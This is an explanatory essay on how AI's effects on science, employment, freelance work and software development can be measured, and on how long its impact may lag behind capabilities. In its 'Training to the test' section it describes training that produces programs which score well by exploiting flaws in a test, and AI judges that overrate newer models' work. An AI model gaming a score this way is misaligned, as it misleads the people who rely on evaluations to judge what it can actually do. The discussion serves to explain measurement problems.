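AI can already propose hypotheses and design experiments, but someone still has to find out which ideas are right. Stanford HAI (2026) finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology and materials science, and notes that experiments remain slow and expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science. These expert judgements don't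 measure how much research has sped up.

Such a bottleneck limits how much AI can speed up science. According to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. By the formula above, a tenfold speed-up requires the work that AI can't accelerate to be at most a tenth of the total, even if everything else is instant. Amodei could still be right if AI reduces the number of experiments scientists need, since the formula assumes that number stays the same.

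### Records of jobs, contracts and code

Records of what employers and clients did rarely show why they did it. Major US companies have cut thousands of customer support jobs at home, but employment in the Philippine call center sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

Employment depends as much on the amount of work as on how quickly people do it. Fortune (2026) cites a 2023 study led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in which an AI assistant raised the hourly productivity of more than 5,000 support agents by an average of 14%. With the same number of customer requests, companies would need about 12% fewer agents. But cheaper service can increase demand, and AI that helps with language can make it easier to move jobs abroad. The same technology could therefore reduce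 jobs in one country and add them in another, and employment totals don't separate its effect from other changes.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million freelance contracts on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, job history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, and price became more useful.

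For most of that period, AI agents could complete almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two sets of work differ, since the index leans towards multimedia projects. But AI can reduce demand for freelancers without finishing whole projects. A client might use a chatbot to write a first draft and hire someone only to edit it. AI also creates new work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects.

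Public records also show how much AI is used in software development. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced about 4% of commits (saved changes to code) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Such counts measure activity better than they measure results, since AI may write longer code that does the same job or split one change into several.

### Training to the test

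A score can also become a worse measure of usefulness because developers are trying to raise it. In 2010 McCluskey worried about an extreme case, in which someone would use AIQ to breed programs. McCluskey thought computers were too weak for this but expected to become less confident of that over time. Developers now rely mostly on reinforcement learning, which, like breeding, strengthens whatever earns a higher score. If the scoring has a flaw, training can produce programs that score well by exploiting it. An automatic test like AIQ is especially vulnerable because a developer can run it millions of times.

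An automatic score can drift away from the quality it is supposed to measure, even when nobody deliberately trains on the test. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human judgements of four earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. From the earlier models to Claude Opus 4.8, the success rate would have appeared to rise roughly sixfold using the judge's scores, when it actually rose about two and a half times.

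For example, in one architecture project GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI judges still operate 3D software poorly. A second agent criticises each project, and the worker keeps revising its work until that agent accepts it, which may have added to the problem. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could show which model was better but not by how much.

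Test designers respond by hiding tasks and replacing tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its index to prevent gaming, and dropped GPQA Diamond, the science test, because models had saturated it. It had previously held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches. Anyone making a yearly chart faces a similar choice between a fixed test, which developers have more time to train for, and a changing one, which makes old and new scores harder to compare.

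### Effects before a crossing

AI systems can affect the world without reaching human level on a general test. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but it would do badly on almost any other task. Stanford HAI describes Aardvark Weather, an AI system that replaces the whole sequence of calculations in a conventional weather forecast. Both programs do valuable work, but they would get low scores on a test that averages results over many kinds of task.

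However, an AI that excels at only one task has limited reach. In ScienceNews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, the computer scientist Fengli Xu describes asking audiences whether AlphaFold would help their research. Few people raise their hands, but 80% to 90% say yes when he asks whether a junior PhD student would help. A reliable AI that can do many things, even one well below the best scientists, could therefore affect more research than an AI that is superhuman at a single task.

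### How long the lag could be

The heads of the leading AI companies expect a short lag. Besides Amodei's estimate, MIT FutureTech cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expects a "golden era for scientific discovery" in the next ten years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who predicts that AI will help discover all of physics. AI research could be one of the first fields to change, and Kan and colleagues include AI self-improvement among the fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most. If AI can do the work of the researchers who build it, each model can help build a better one, and the resulting systems might overcome many of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere.

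AI companies are also unusually well placed to use their own products, because most of their work happens on computers, they get new models before anyone else, and a small improvement can be worth a lot of money to them.

The lag could be longer because research and business both depend on more than ability. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. The computing power needed for experiments may also limit AI research. Kan and colleagues expect AI's impact, which is already very uneven across the economy, to become more uneven. MIT FutureTech describes itself as "cautiously ambivalent" about the company leaders' predictions.

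The history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI, because companies can install software in an afternoon. But even daily use may have little effect if a laboratory still runs the same number of experiments, and rebuilding a laboratory or factory around AI takes much longer than installing the software.

The bottleneck formula shows why the same evidence can support both views. If AI instantly did a quarter of an AI company's research and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.33 times as fast. If AI did 90%, it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. These figures simplify by treating the share of research as a share of hours. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, so a steady rise in AI's share could produce modest effects for years and then very large ones within months. If those tasks include running experiments on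 scarce chips, better models alone may not remove that bottleneck.
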